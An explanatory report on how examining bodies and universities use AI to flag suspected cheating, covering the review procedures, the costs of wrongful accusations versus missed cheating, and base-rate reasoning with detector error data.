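# Human Review and Automated Verdicts When AI Flags Exam Candidates and Students

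## From a system's flag to a decision about a candidate

Examining bodies and universities use artificial intelligence (AI) to look for cheating in exams and written work. Software analyses recordings of people who take tests at home, compares their typing rhythm, checks their faces against identity documents and estimates whether a machine wrote an essay. It then produces flags, which are signals that someone should look at a case. A finding is an institution's formal conclusion that a candidate broke the rules, and the candidate can lose a credential or be left with a disciplinary record as a result. Most bodies that use such software say that it only flags and that people make the findings. Several steps lie between a flag and a finding, and some can harm a candidate well before anyone reaches a conclusion.

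### One case, stage by stage

Marta, an invented candidate, sits an English test at home because a university wants her result by the end of the month. The stages of her case follow several testing organisations' published rules, which differ in detail.

Her case starts with identification and recording. Educational Testing Service (ETS) runs the TOEFL English test. For candidates at home, ETS's *TOEFL iBT Test Security* describes face recognition before the test, a live proctor (exam supervisor) and a second camera behind the candidate. The language-learning company Duolingo, which has its own English test, records the session through the computer, microphone, keyboard and mouse and examines it afterwards. Marta has accepted the test's terms before anyone suspects her of anything. Under ETS's *TOEFL iBT Information Bulletin*, anyone who registers agrees that ETS may store and use audio,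 video and biometric data, and ETS reserves the right to cancel a result it judges invalid.

Software then turns the recording into numbers. Suppose one model analyses Marta's typing and gives her session a high score for copying from another text. Hao and Fauss (2024) explain in *Test Security in Remote Testing Age* that such a classifier usually produces a value on a continuous scale, which becomes "cheating" or "not cheating" only once someone sets a threshold. The score ranks Marta's session against others, but it is not in itself the probability that she cheated.

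People at the testing organisation chose the threshold, or cut-off, before Marta began her test. A lower cut-off catches more cheats but also flags more honest candidates. *When Machines Mislead*, a paper by three Duolingo researchers (Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee, 2025), uses a cut-off that flags an estimated 1% of the test takers who were not copying. Marta's score is above the cut-off, so the software flags her session without a person having looked at it.

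How the flag affects Marta at this point depends on the organisation. Duolingo has a human proctor review every session before it releases a result, normally within 48 hours, so she may lose only a little time. ETS can hold a result for investigation if it considers its information sufficient, and the candidate cannot send the result to anyone until the investigation ends. For someone with a deadline at the end of the month, a long hold can do as much damage as a cancellation, even though nobody has found anything against her.

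Next, a reviewer opens the recording, knowing that the system has flagged it. Duolingo's proctors are told to treat the flag as a preliminary alert and look for independent evidence, and they may uphold or reject the flag. If the reviewer rejects it, the case ends and Marta may never learn about it.

If the reviewer upholds the flag, Marta may only then hear about it for the first time. By the time she reads the notice, other people have assembled a file and her time to respond has started to run. In the United States, ETS writes to the test taker before it cancels a result as invalid, explains its concerns and considers any reply. GMAC, which runs the GMAT business-school test, emails candidates before a planned cancellation and typically allows seven calendar days for an appeal. It also cancels some results without notice, for instance when a proctor has seen the candidate break a rule.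 If a candidate does not answer in writing, the Law School Admission Council (LSAC) decides the case without a hearing, and the candidate loses the right to appeal.

The organisation may then conclude that Marta cheated, or only that it cannot trust her result. Cancelling a result on the second ground is called score invalidation. ETS distinguishes the two in *Why and How ETS Questions Test Scores*, its 2017 booklet for teacher-licensing candidates. In an invalidation case, one office prepares the file and a separate panel reviews it. If even one member of the panel sees no substantial evidence of invalidity, ETS reports the result. In some programmes, the client that commissioned the test decides instead. Candidates in invalidation cases may choose a free retest or a refund. If ETS finds misconduct, it may move the case to a different procedure and withdraw those options.

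The sanction depends on the kind of decision. ETS can cancel the result, keep the fee, notify every institution that received it, ban the candidate from its tests and refer the matter to the police. LSAC may also restrict the format in which a candidate takes its test in future.

Marta's last resort is an appeal, where one exists. ETS accepts no appeal against its cancellation decisions, though it may offer arbitration to people who tested in the United States. In the teacher-licensing procedure, the arbitrator reads only the documents the panel had, so a candidate cannot add evidence they held back earlier. Even a successful challenge may be decided after the university's deadline.

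### What the systems look for

None of the systems measures cheating directly. Each measures something that tends to accompany it.

The most familiar systems analyse video and sound. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (Bulut, Beiting-Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes how they estimate where a candidate is looking, count the faces in view, recognise objects such as calculators and detect background noise that might be a helper's voice. *AI Cards* (Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of an imaginary product that raises an alarm when a student looks away, leaves the room or is no longer alone. The paper's list of risks includes extra false alarms for students who wear glasses or whose health or disability affects how their faces move.

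Identity checks test whether the person present is the person registered. ETS compares the identity document with a live photograph and repeats the check at random moments during the test. This would miss a hired helper who controls the computer from elsewhere, because the registered candidate stays in front of the camera. Niu, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Keystroke Analysis in Digital Test Security*, therefore build a behavioural fingerprint from typing and mouse movements and search for sessions that are supposedly by different people but look like the work of one person.

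The same researchers use typing rhythm to detect copying. Their model takes in how long the candidate holds each key, the gaps between keys, and the cursor's position in the text, but not which letters the candidate types. They assume that people type differently when transcribing a ready-made answer than when composing their own. They trained and tested the model on 12,000 samples from sessions where proctors had confirmed outside help and 126,000 from sessions that proctors had cleared. A high score therefore means that the typing resembles samples from sessions where proctors confirmed outside help, so the model can reproduce the proctors' mistakes. Kumar, a researcher at Bucknell University who studies similar methods with his students, cautions that typing patterns are not ready to be the sole basis for deciding a misconduct case.

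Detectors of machine-written text often rely on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a given language model. Hao and Fauss found that essays by ChatGPT fell within a much narrower band of perplexity than essays by people. Perplexity separated the two groups almost perfectly for essays of 400 to 600 words, but generally could not for essays under about 100 words. They also acknowledge that with enough paraphrasing there is no sure way to tell. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) cites a 2023 test in which fourteen detectors had an overall accuracy below 80% and missed about half of the machine-written passages that someone had edited or machine-paraphrased. Both results concern the text generators of a few years ago.

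Improbable answer patterns are the oldest kind of evidence, and analysts can detect them without a camera. They look for two candidates whose answers match too closely, answers given implausibly fast, or a result far out of line with earlier ones. Bulut and colleagues say that such statistics should be used to judge whether a result is valid, not to identify cheats, which is consistent with the distinction ETS draws between an invalid result and misconduct.

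Some systems also log screen events. *Early Prediction of AI-Assisted Cheating Risk in Online Exams Through Learning Analytics* (2026) sorted 52 students into 23 at high risk and 29 at low risk by counting how often they copied questions, right-clicked or switched to another window. All three actions broke the exam's instructions, but a student can right-click out of habit, and the study describes its labels as a proxy for risk rather than verified AI use.

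### Right and wrong flags among 10,000 candidates

Because the signals are indirect, a system flags some honest candidates (false positives) and misses some who cheated (false negatives). An invented cohort shows how the numbers are related.

Suppose 10,000 candidates take a test and 200 of them cheat. The base rate, the share of candidates who cheat, is 2%. The system flags 80% of the cheaters and 1% of the honest candidates.

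| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cheated | 160 (right flags) | 40 (false negatives) | 200 |
| Honest | 98 (false positives) | 9,702 (rightly left alone) | 9,800 |
| Total | 258 | 9,742 | 10,000 |

The false-positive rate is the share of honest candidates who are flagged, here 98 out of 9,800, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged candidates who did cheat, here 160 out of 258, or about 62%. The two are easy to confuse. A reviewer who hears that the system has a false-positive rate of 1% may conclude that a flagged candidate is 99% certain to have cheated, but 38% of the flagged candidates in this cohort are honest. To judge how likely it is that a flagged candidate cheated, the reviewer needs the precision, which depends on the base rate of cheating as well as on the software.

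The 1% false positive rate in the example is realistic. Niu and colleagues report how many copiers their model catches at that rate, because practical use requires few false positives. The 80% and the 2% are assumptions chosen for round numbers.

The same person can be a false positive at one stage of a case and not at the next. All 98 honest candidates are false positives when the system flags them. Those whom a reviewer clears are not false positives at the finding, although they may have waited for a result in the meantime. A reviewer can also catch cheats the system missed, but only by reviewing more than the flagged sessions. Bulut and colleagues describe a controlled study in which six of 30 students cheated as instructed. The proctoring software flagged none of the six, and people who watched the recordings caught one, which left five false negatives. Six cheats are too few for a reliable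 rate, but the study shows that an error count means little unless you know which stage it comes from.

### Who makes the decision

What becomes of the 258 flags depends on who, if anyone, stands between the flag and the outcome.

In some cases no person reviews the flag before it takes effect. When the TOEFL software detects a screen-sharing or remote-access tool during a home test, it ends the session permanently, unless it classes the program as harmless, in which case the session pauses and the candidate can restart it. ETS describes no human judgement between detection and termination. This automated verdict is fairly simple, because whether a program is running is a question of fact and ETS tells candidates beforehand to switch such programs off. But the software cannot determine why the program was running, so a candidate who forgot to close one may lose the session as a cheat would.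 In the invented cohort, an automated verdict on every flag would penalise all 98 honest candidates.

In other cases the system flags and a person decides. In the arrangement Duolingo describes, the proctor has the recording, must look for evidence other than the flag, and can reject the flag if there is none. Some of the 98 should then be cleared, though some of the 160 cheats may be too if the recording happens to show nothing.

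Under another arrangement, a person only signs off what the system has decided. The record looks the same as one from a real review, with a flag, a reviewer's name and an outcome, but the reviewer has added nothing because they lacked the time, information or authority to disagree. Reviewers who have all three can still add nothing because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough independent checking. Participants in a workshop on computing education, reported in *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026), observed that moving from live proctors to recordings with AI flags had increased the reviewing workload, which adds to the pressure on reviewers. Bulut and colleagues cite research by one proctoring company which found that people reviewed only around 10% of the videos its system had flagged. The figure does not show whether institutions ignored the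 other flags or acted on them without review, but the company stopped selling proctoring by AI alone.

Even trained reviewers with clear instructions can approve flags without really judging them. Belzak and colleagues planted fake copying flags on sessions that Duolingo had already certified as clean. Proctors who did not know about the experiment upheld about half of the flags in a first study and 29% in a second, after Duolingo had revised its guidelines. The same procedure therefore gave some test takers little more than a signature while others got a real decision, and an individual's file may not show which they received. This makes the signed-off verdict the hard case for every question about human review, including how many of the 98 honest candidates it protects and whether a court should regard the decision as a human one.

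## What a wrong accusation costs and what missed cheating costs

A reviewer can uphold a flag against an honest candidate or clear one who cheated, and these mistakes harm different people.

| Who pays | When an institution finds an honest candidate guilty | When nobody catches a cheat |
|---|---|---|
| The candidate | Loses a credential, scholarship, visa or job; spends months on the case; keeps a record | Usually gains, but learns less |
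| Other candidates | Fear that ordinary habits will draw a flag | Lose places and rank; feel pressure to cheat as well |
| The institution | Appeals, lawsuits, students' distrust | Results that prove less; trouble with regulators |
| Employers and the public | Lose a qualified person | Rely on unqualified people and on credentials that mean less |

### Costs of accusing an honest candidate

A candidate wrongly found to have cheated loses whatever they needed the result for, which is often worth more than the mark. Thousands of foreign students in Britain lost their visas after ETS questioned their results in its TOEIC English test in 2014. The Independent's *Who loses when AI detection tools fail?* describes a smaller case. Marley Stevens, a student at the University of North Georgia, got a zero for a paper in October 2023 after it was flagged for AI use. She had used Grammarly, a writing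 checker that the university recommended. She spent six months on the case and her appeal, and the zero lowered her average enough that she lost a scholarship.

The procedure is hard even on people who expect to win. Lucie Vágnerová, an education consultant, told the newspaper that many accused students cannot sleep or need counselling, and that cases at American colleges take at least several weeks and sometimes months. Students who talk to a consultant are probably in more trouble than most accused students, so the average case may be milder.

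A long procedure also gives innocent people a reason to confess. At Louisiana State University (LSU), suspected AI cases overwhelmed the accountability board and many students waited weeks for an outcome, according to Black Enterprise's *LSU Community Is In Shambles Due To AI ‘Cheating’ Allegations*, which relays reporting by the broadcaster WAFB. A student WAFB calls Sarah said she had admitted using AI because a scholarship required her grades and an appeal would have delayed them. She implies that she had not used it, though only her own word supports this. If she had not, confessing still made sense, because she could have won the appeal too late to keep the scholarship.

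Such admissions also distort the evidence. Sarah's file contains a confession, so anyone who later counts confirmed cases will count hers as a correct flag. A university that treats admissions as proof that its detector is accurate will overestimate the share of its flags that are correct, and a more painful procedure will make the flags look more accurate.

The threat of a wrong accusation also affects students nobody has accused, whom a count of wrong findings would leave out. Dickinson's *AI enforcement apparatus exists to punish the anxious middle* draws on three focus groups and a survey of more than a thousand students. One history and film student who writes her own essays told him that she had stopped using semicolons because she feared a detector would flag them as a sign of AI.

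### Costs of missing a cheat

Missed cheating also harms honest candidates. The student who avoids semicolons said she had received marks in the 60s for her own work while someone who used AI got 75, a first, the top class of degree in Britain. Where places are limited, a candidate who gets in by cheating also keeps someone else out, though usually nobody can say whom. Coghlan, Miller and Paterson (2020), in *Good Proctor or "Big Brother"?*, add that honest students who know others are cheating must choose between their interests and their integrity, and may feel the university has let them down.

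Some honest students then start using AI themselves. Dickinson reports, at second hand, on a diligent international student who avoided AI, received a lower second and then began to use it to get the grades for a good master's course. Another student, on a health-related course, said that fear of losing their place probably put them off. Both accounts fit a simple calculation. If the penalty for cheating hurts four times as much as the gain helps, a student who weighs only those two things will cheat whenever the chance of detection is below one in five. False accusations also weaken deterrence, because a student who risks punishment even when honest has less to lose by cheating.

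Employers and universities rely on results that they cannot check themselves. In *We all must do more to prevent AI coursework cheating*, Sir Ian Bauckham, head of Ofqual, which regulates school and vocational qualifications in England, argues that a grade for AI-generated work is meaningless and that people who trust it will misjudge what a student can do. If enough grades are like that, the qualification becomes less valuable to people who earned it honestly.

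It is hard to establish how much cheating goes unnoticed. The Office for Students' *Artificial intelligence in higher education* (2026) introduces research that England's university regulator carried out with the charity Advance HE through roundtables, interviews and an online survey. Goldbach's *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (2026) reports that 244 staff and 91 students from at least 127 institutions took part. It also reports the conclusions that students can use AI to complete many assessments to a high standard with little engagement, and that they can frequently do so without reliable detection. Goldbach sells technology that documents how students write, so he has an interest in other methods failing, but the findings he quotes are the regulator's.

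*England’s regulator calls for return to in-person exams due to AI*, UA.News' account of a Guardian report on the research, adds that students described classmates who boasted of undetected AI use. Participants also said some students finish an assignment in minutes and get grades similar to those of students who worked without AI. The regulator warned that institutions without reliable ways to check knowledge could face sanctions. The research is good evidence that staff and students have lost confidence in unsupervised work, but it gives no rate of undetected cheating.

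Turnitin, whose software many universities use to check submissions, has published figures on AI use. *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (Jha, 2026) reports that 53.6% of Australian tertiary submissions in Turnitin's system between October 2025 and April 2026 used some form of AI, and that 10% contained more than 80% AI-written text. Neither figure is a rate of misconduct because, as Jha points out, a high score may reflect use that the student disclosed and the university allowed. The detector also misses some AI-written text and flags some human writing, so even the 10% figure can't be used as an upper or lower limit on cheating.

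In licensing, missed cheating can harm people who never took the exam. Patients have no practical way to test a surgeon's knowledge, so they rely on the licensing body to have done so.

Examining bodies sometimes respond to missed cheating by restricting remote exams for everyone. ACCA, an international accountancy body, announced in December 2025 that it would end most remote exams from March 2026, and LSAC announced that it would do the same for its law school admission test, the LSAT, from August 2026. Coghlan and colleagues say home exams help people who live far away, people with limited mobility, and parents who need to sit exams at unusual hours. Honest candidates in these groups lose those benefits when a body ends remote exams because others cheated.

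If markers become more suspicious but their evidence is no stronger, they miss less cheating but wrongly accuse more students, and someone has to decide how many of each error to accept. FE News' *New report recommends better assessment design to tackle potential AI threat* describes a large Open University study from 2024 in which training helped markers find more AI use but also led them to accuse more honest students.

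### Whether a false accusation is worse

The usual case for treating the false accusation as the worse error has four premises.

One argument for treating a wrong accusation as worse than missed cheating is that the accusation harms a single identifiable person, while missed cheating does a little damage to many. Stevens lost a scholarship, but one unearned pass lowers the value of everyone else's degree by an amount nobody would notice. The best objection is that a loss is no smaller when nobody can identify who suffered it. If a cheat takes the last place on a course, someone else misses out and may lose as much as a candidate with a cancelled result. The premise holds where the damage does spread thinly, as in a pass-or-fail course with no limit on places.

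It also matters who does the harm. A university that punishes an honest student causes the harm itself, but when it misses cheating, it only fails to prevent harm that the cheat does to others. Many people judge causing harm more severely than allowing it. But an examining body also acts when it passes a cheat, because it issues a certificate that other people rely on. This weakens the distinction, especially for licensing bodies, whose main purpose is to vouch for people. Some difference remains even for them, because the cheat deceived the body, while a false finding is the body's own judgement.

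Defenders of the asymmetry add that a false finding is hard to undo. A successful appeal may come too late, as it might for Marta, and a disciplinary record can hurt someone's later job applications. But missed cheating can be even harder to undo. No appeal can reverse a resulting injury to a patient, and nobody may ever look for the missed cheat, whereas a wrongly accused candidate knows about the mistake and has every reason to fight it. The OIA, which handles student complaints in England and Wales, states in its *Casework note complaints relating to AI and academic misconduct* that its data cannot show how much AI use universities fail to detect.

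The remaining premise is that a false finding condemns someone who did nothing wrong. Declaring an honest person dishonest is an injustice even if the person loses nothing else. Candidates displaced by a cheat have done nothing wrong either, but nobody declares them dishonest, so their situation does little to weaken the premise. However, the premise applies only to decisions that condemn someone. An institution that asks a candidate to retake a test has not called anyone a cheat, at least on paper.

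All four premises of the argument hold for a first-year essay. If a student submits a machine-written essay undetected, they get an undeserved mark, often in a year that counts little towards the degree, and later assessments give the university more chances to find out what they know. A false finding can stay on a student's record and lead to the loss of a scholarship. In a single case, therefore, a false positive is a much worse error than missed cheating.

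A university still has to worry about what happens if every student learns that machine-written essays pass, but it can address this without convicting on weaker evidence. HEPI's *Catching the wrong students* (2026) calls on universities to rely less on essays where they cannot reliably tell AI use from legitimate help with writing. Dickinson proposes requiring students to show that they understand what they submit, and says students have repeatedly told him that they use AI to learn when they expect to be questioned about their work. Either change could reduce missed cheating without more accusations.

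Suppose a future surgeon passes a licensing exam by buying the questions in advance. The harm may fall on several patients, each as identifiable as an accused candidate, and it may be permanent. The body that issued the licence would share responsibility. Three of the premises are therefore much weaker here, and only the premise that condemning an honest person is unjust remains as strong.

Even so, not every missed cheat leads to an injured patient. Some people who cheat know enough to practise safely, and surgeons train for years under supervision after they qualify. As an invented example, suppose that one undetected cheat in five is incompetent and that later training stops nine out of ten of the incompetent ones. One undetected cheat in 50 would then become an unsafe surgeon. A licensing body needs estimates of these rates before it can claim that patient safety outweighs a ruined career.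 If each unsafe surgeon would injure many patients, one in 50 could still be far too many.

The argument is therefore a good reason to protect candidates from false findings of misconduct, especially where missed cheating does little damage. It does not show that every action against an honest candidate is worse than every case of missed cheating.

### Blackstone's ratio

The best-known attempt to quantify the difference between the two errors comes from criminal law. In the 1760s, the English jurist William Blackstone wrote in his *Commentaries on the Laws of England* that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. The American legal scholar Alexander Volokh collected many other writers' numbers in *n Guilty Men* (1997), and they range from one to a thousand. None of these numbers, including Blackstone's, came from measuring the harm the two errors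 do.

Blackstone's ratio can give absurd results when it is treated as a count of errors. In the earlier invented cohort, 200 of 10,000 candidates cheated. Suppose that one procedure condemns ten honest candidates and misses 50 cheats, or five missed cheats for each false finding. Another condemns 20 honest candidates and misses all 200 cheats, or ten for each false finding. Only the second procedure meets Blackstone's number, although it makes more errors of both kinds and every one of its findings is wrong. The philosopher Larry Laudan, in *Truth, Error, and Criminal Law* (2006), was among those who criticised using a ratio of errors to judge whether a system of trials is sound.

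Blackstone's number makes more sense as a ratio of harms, a judgement that one false finding is as bad as ten missed cheats. The first procedure then does 10 × 10 + 50 = 150 units of harm and the second does 20 × 10 + 200 = 400, which correctly ranks the first as better. No single ratio suits both the essay and the surgeon, because the harm from a missed cheat differs so much between them. Blackstone was also writing about courts that could hang people, so his ratio has no special authority when the penalty is a cancelled test.

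A fixed ratio still has an advantage, because an institution that commits to one in advance cannot quietly lower its protection for honest candidates when cases pile up or a scandal embarrasses it. Publishing a separate ratio for each consequence it may impose would keep that advantage, and seems a better use of Blackstone's idea than one ratio for everything.

### How the consequence changes the ratio

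An institution that doubts a result can often choose between responses that would do different amounts of harm if the candidate were innocent. One might judge an unnecessary free retest a tenth as bad as missing a cheat, a wrongly cancelled result three times as bad, and a false finding of misconduct 20 times as bad. These figures are invented, but their order is plausible, and it means the same evidence can justify a retest but fall far short of justifying a finding of misconduct.

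A free retest does the least harm because it produces new evidence. If the second sitting is secure, an honest candidate can usually show the same ability again, while someone who relied on stolen questions or a hidden helper usually cannot. The retest also reduces the harm of missed cheating, since the institution does not have to accept the first result just because it cannot prove misconduct.

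A retest can still harm an honest candidate, who loses time, may miss a deadline and may have a bad day. If all 98 wrongly flagged candidates in the invented cohort had to resit and nine in ten passed again, about ten honest people would still lose their result. Someone who took the exam years earlier may have forgotten material they knew then. A retest also cannot settle who wrote an old essay. A university can question the student about it, but that tests what the student understands now.

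For an applicant facing a deadline, having a score invalidated without a retest can in practice do as much harm as a finding of misconduct. A finding adds the accusation itself, and often a ban or a record. ETS offers a choice between a retest and a refund, which reduces the harm from its mistakes, although a refund does not replace a missed place at university.

Universities can also reduce the consequences. The OIA considers it good practice to respond to minor or first cases by teaching the student the rules instead of punishing them. An error then does less harm, but it may also be harder to notice, since the OIA suspects that students complain less when the penalty is light. A fall in complaints after such a change would not prove that the university had become more accurate.

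The United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which doctors must pass to practise in the country, has shown how hard it is to keep invalidating a result separate from accusing the examinee. On 31 January 2024, USMLE (2024) announced that it had found a pattern of anomalous performance associated with Nepal, had invalidated the earlier results of a group of examinees and would require them to take validation exams. It said that highly irregular patterns can indicate earlier access to secure exam content. The announcement concerned the validity of the results and did not accuse any particular examinee of cheating.

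The practical effect was still severe. Intealth's *Statement on Invalidation of USMLE Examination Scores* (2024) pointed out that applicants for its ECFMG certificate, which doctors trained abroad need to enter American hospital training, must pass two of the exams. Without valid results, they no longer met that requirement. The National Resident Matching Program, which matches graduates with hospital training posts, issued a position statement after receiving inquiries from applicants only weeks before it was due to announce that year's matches (NRMP, 2024).

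Latika Giri, a medical graduate from Kathmandu, sued the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), one of the bodies behind the exam, on 12 February. According to The Hospitalist, she claimed that it had broken its own procedures by invalidating results before examinees could argue their case. More than 2,700 people complained in a petition that the announcement cast a shadow over the many Nepali doctors who had passed honestly. One affected doctor described her mental anguish in the South China Morning Post's *‘Discrimination’: Nepal doctors outraged after US licensing exam invalidates their scores*, which also reported that a court order had suspended the deadline USMLE had set for the examinees.

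On 23 February, Judge Christopher Cooper refused to restore the scores of the 832 graduates, Giri among them, while the case continued. MDedge's *Judge Won't Overturn Invalidated USMLE Scores* reports that he gave public safety as the first reason. He dismissed *Giri v. NBME* on 27 January 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Nepali Test-Takers Fail in Bias Suit Against Medical Examiners* (2025), he held that Giri and her fellow plaintiff, Swechha Shrestha, had waived their claims by signing release forms and had not stated a valid claim of discrimination in any case. Neither ruling established which of the 832 had cheated.

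Judge Cooper's appeal to public safety strongly supports withholding credentials until a doctor passes a validation exam, but it is a weaker justification for a public announcement that linked a whole country to suspect results. USMLE may have wanted to explain an unusual step to hospitals and others who use its scores, but the announcement spread suspicion to Nepali doctors whose results USMLE had never questioned. An institution that invalidates scores because it cannot prove misconduct has to count that suspicion among the harms.

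### When a reviewer clears the flag

A flag does almost no harm if a reviewer rejects it within the normal waiting time and the candidate never hears of it. Duolingo's proctors review every session, so a flagged candidate there loses no more privacy than other candidates.

Accused candidates may spend weeks gathering drafts and worrying before they are cleared, and they can lose a job if the institution withholds their result in the meantime, as a nursing student at Australian Catholic University said had happened to her. Judging the system only by its final decision would ignore most of what such a student lost. A student may also be wrongly accused repeatedly if a detector reacts to a consistent feature of their writing style. According to The Independent, Ailsa Ostovitz, a 17-year-old in the Washington area, told NPR that teachers had wrongly accused her over three assignments in two classes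 within one school year.

These small harms add up, because a system can wrongly flag many more people than an institution wrongly condemns. If a cleared flag is a fiftieth as bad as a false finding, flagging and then clearing all 98 honest candidates in the invented cohort does about as much harm as two false findings. An institution can reduce this harm by releasing results on time, contacting candidates only after a reviewer has found something to ask about, and deleting rejected flags so they do not prejudice the next reviewer.

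## How likely it is that a flagged candidate cheated

A reviewer of a flagged file needs to know how often candidates with that kind of flag have cheated. In the invented cohort of 10,000, 38% of the flags were wrong, even though the system flagged only 1% of honest candidates.

### From error rates to a probability

Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, connects these two figures. Call the base rate b, the share of cheats that the system flags s, and the false-positive rate f. Out of all candidates, a share b × s cheated and have a flag, while a share (1 − b) × f are honest and have one. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

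precision = (b × s) ÷ (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

For the cohort, the probability that a flagged candidate cheated is 0.016 ÷ (0.016 + 0.0098), or 62%. With the same software, this probability would change if more or fewer of the 10,000 candidates cheated.

| Base rate | Cheats flagged | Honest candidates flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5% | 40 | about 100 | 71% |
| 2% | 160 | 98 | 38% |
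| 10% | 800 | 90 | 10% |

Most candidates are honest in all three cases, so the number of wrong flags barely changes, while the number of correct flags grows twentyfold. About 55% of candidates would have to cheat for 99% of this system's flags to be correct.

Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, shows the same effect with an imaginary detector that correctly classifies 95% of both human and machine texts. Only 16% of its flags are correct if 1% of essays are machine-written, compared with 95% if half are. A university that saw the detector demonstrated on an even mix of essays could badly misjudge how likely its own flagged students are to have cheated.

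### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a flag indicates cheating. It is the rate at which the system flags cheats divided by the rate at which it flags honest candidates, here 80% ÷ 1% = 80. A reviewer multiplies the odds that a candidate cheated by this ratio. With a base rate of 2%, the odds are 1 to 49 before a flag and 80 to 49 after it, which is again a probability of 62%.

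Forensic scientists who compare disputed texts multiply the odds before the evidence by the likelihood ratio to get the odds after it, as *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (2026) sets out. It is up to whoever decides the case to set the odds before the evidence.

A detector's score can be converted into a likelihood ratio only after someone has measured how often each score occurs among texts of known origin. According to *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026), every existing method for testing whether a particular person wrote a text needs this separate calibration.

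A figure such as "98% AI-generated" is hard to interpret on its own. Schnell points out that it may be a rescaled score, an estimate of how many sentences look machine-written, or a rank within some reference collection. In the best case, it is a real probability from tests in which machines wrote half the essays. The odds that a machine wrote a given essay were then 1 to 1 before the result and 49 to 1 after it, so the likelihood ratio is 49. In a class where machines wrote 2% of the essays, the odds start at 1 to 49 and the same evidence raises them only to 1 to 1, so a student with a 98% result is as likely to be honest as not.

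A reviewer who sees only that a candidate was flagged also cannot tell how strong the evidence was. Suppose that 120 of the 160 flagged cheats in the cohort had very high scores, but only 10 of the 98 flagged honest candidates did. Then 92% of the flags with very high scores are right, but only 31% of the other flags are.

Further evidence multiplies the odds again if its errors are independent of the first system's, so a second such system with a ratio of 80 would raise the odds to about 130 to 1. But if both systems react to the same smooth prose, an honest student who triggers one will probably trigger the other, and their agreement adds little. In *Heads we win, tails you lose*, Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026) make this objection to universities that check a flagged essay with several detectors.

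### How often AI-text detectors err

GPTZero and Pangram, two companies that sell detectors of machine-written text, claim false-positive rates below 1%, based on their own benchmark evaluations.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, tested both products and a third, Originality.ai, in the versions available in June 2026. It collected 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all published before 2022. It then had three recent language models write 297 passages from a plain prompt of a few words. For another 297, the models first read five passages by one of the 99 writers and were told to imitate the style.

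| Error | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Human text flagged as AI | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 (4%) |
| Plainly prompted AI text missed | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 (1%) | 1 of 297 (under 1%) |
| Style-imitating AI text missed | 30 of 297 (10%) | 32 of 297 (11%) | 53 of 297 (18%) |

These results are much better than those of 2023 detectors, and they make it hard to maintain that such software cannot work at all. But they do not show that Pangram and GPTZero never flag an honest writer. If the passages were independent, a detector with a true false-positive rate of 0.6% would still produce no false positives in about one in twenty tests of this size. With a 0.6% rate, if 2% of a cohort of 10,000 cheated and the detector caught all of them, it would flag 200 cheats and 59 honest writers, so 23% of the flags would be wrong. Each author supplied five passages, so the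 passages are not fully independent, which makes the uncertainty greater. The authors were also experienced writers, and students may write differently.

Of Originality.ai's 19 false positives, 16 were fiction passages, and it flagged 10% of the human-written fiction. At its overall false positive rate of 4%, it would wrongly flag about 376 candidates in the same cohort and correctly flag about 199.

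Each of the three detectors missed 24% to 29% of the scientific passages that imitated an author. Epoch did not test other ways of disguising machine text. When disguise works, the remaining flags also become less reliable. If the system in the invented cohort caught only 40% of the cheats, it would flag 80 of them and the same 98 honest candidates, so more than half of its flags would be wrong.

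### The unknown base rate

An institution that trusts these error rates must still estimate how many of its own candidates cheat, and surveys are a poor guide. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* cites a review of self-report surveys in which 29.9% of students admitted cheating in online exams before the pandemic and 54.7% during it. The reviewers warned that students probably underreport cheating. Also, a student who admits to cheating in some online exam may not have cheated in the one under investigation.

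In some settings the base rate may be very high. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) used GPTZero, with free access from the company, to check nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. GPTZero flagged virtually no essays from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have had much influence. In the 2025 cycle it flagged at least one essay as primarily machine-written for 56% of applicants, although applicants had to attest that they had not used generative AI.

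Without knowing how many candidates cheated, an institution can still calculate the largest share of its flags that could be wrong. The number of wrong flags is at most the false-positive rate times the number of candidates, and the institution can divide that by the number of flags. Suppose GPTZero wrongly flagged 1% of honest essays. Each applicant submitted five, so up to 5% of honest applicants would have received a false flag. Fewer than one in ten of the flagged applicants would then be honest, so most flags in that pool are probably right.

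The limit is reliable only if the false-positive rate used to calculate it is accurate. In the invented cohort, the system flags 258 candidates. If the vendor claimed a false-positive rate of 1% but the true rate were 2%, and the system still caught 80% of cheats, those 258 flags would mean the whole cohort had about 74 cheats, and 77% of the flags would be wrong.

A reviewer must also decide which group's base rate to use. Isley and colleagues found that 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic applicants had flagged essays. Starting from the higher figure for an international applicant might make the estimate more accurate on average, but it would treat nationality as evidence of cheating. Using one rate for everyone who takes the exam avoids this but may be less accurate.

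### Why the truth is hard to establish

Measuring a false-positive rate requires texts or recordings that are known to be honest. Developers of text detectors mostly use writing from before modern AI. Turnitin, for example, reported testing its detector on 700,000 papers submitted before 2019. Bassett and colleagues argue that students now read a great deal of machine-written prose and may have begun to write like it, so old papers may no longer represent how honest students write.

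*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 642 published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Neither detector flagged any abstracts from 2013–2015. Of the original abstracts from 2023–2025, Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero 8.9%. The paper does not count these flags as confirmed errors, because the abstracts' writers may have used AI and nobody recorded whether they did.

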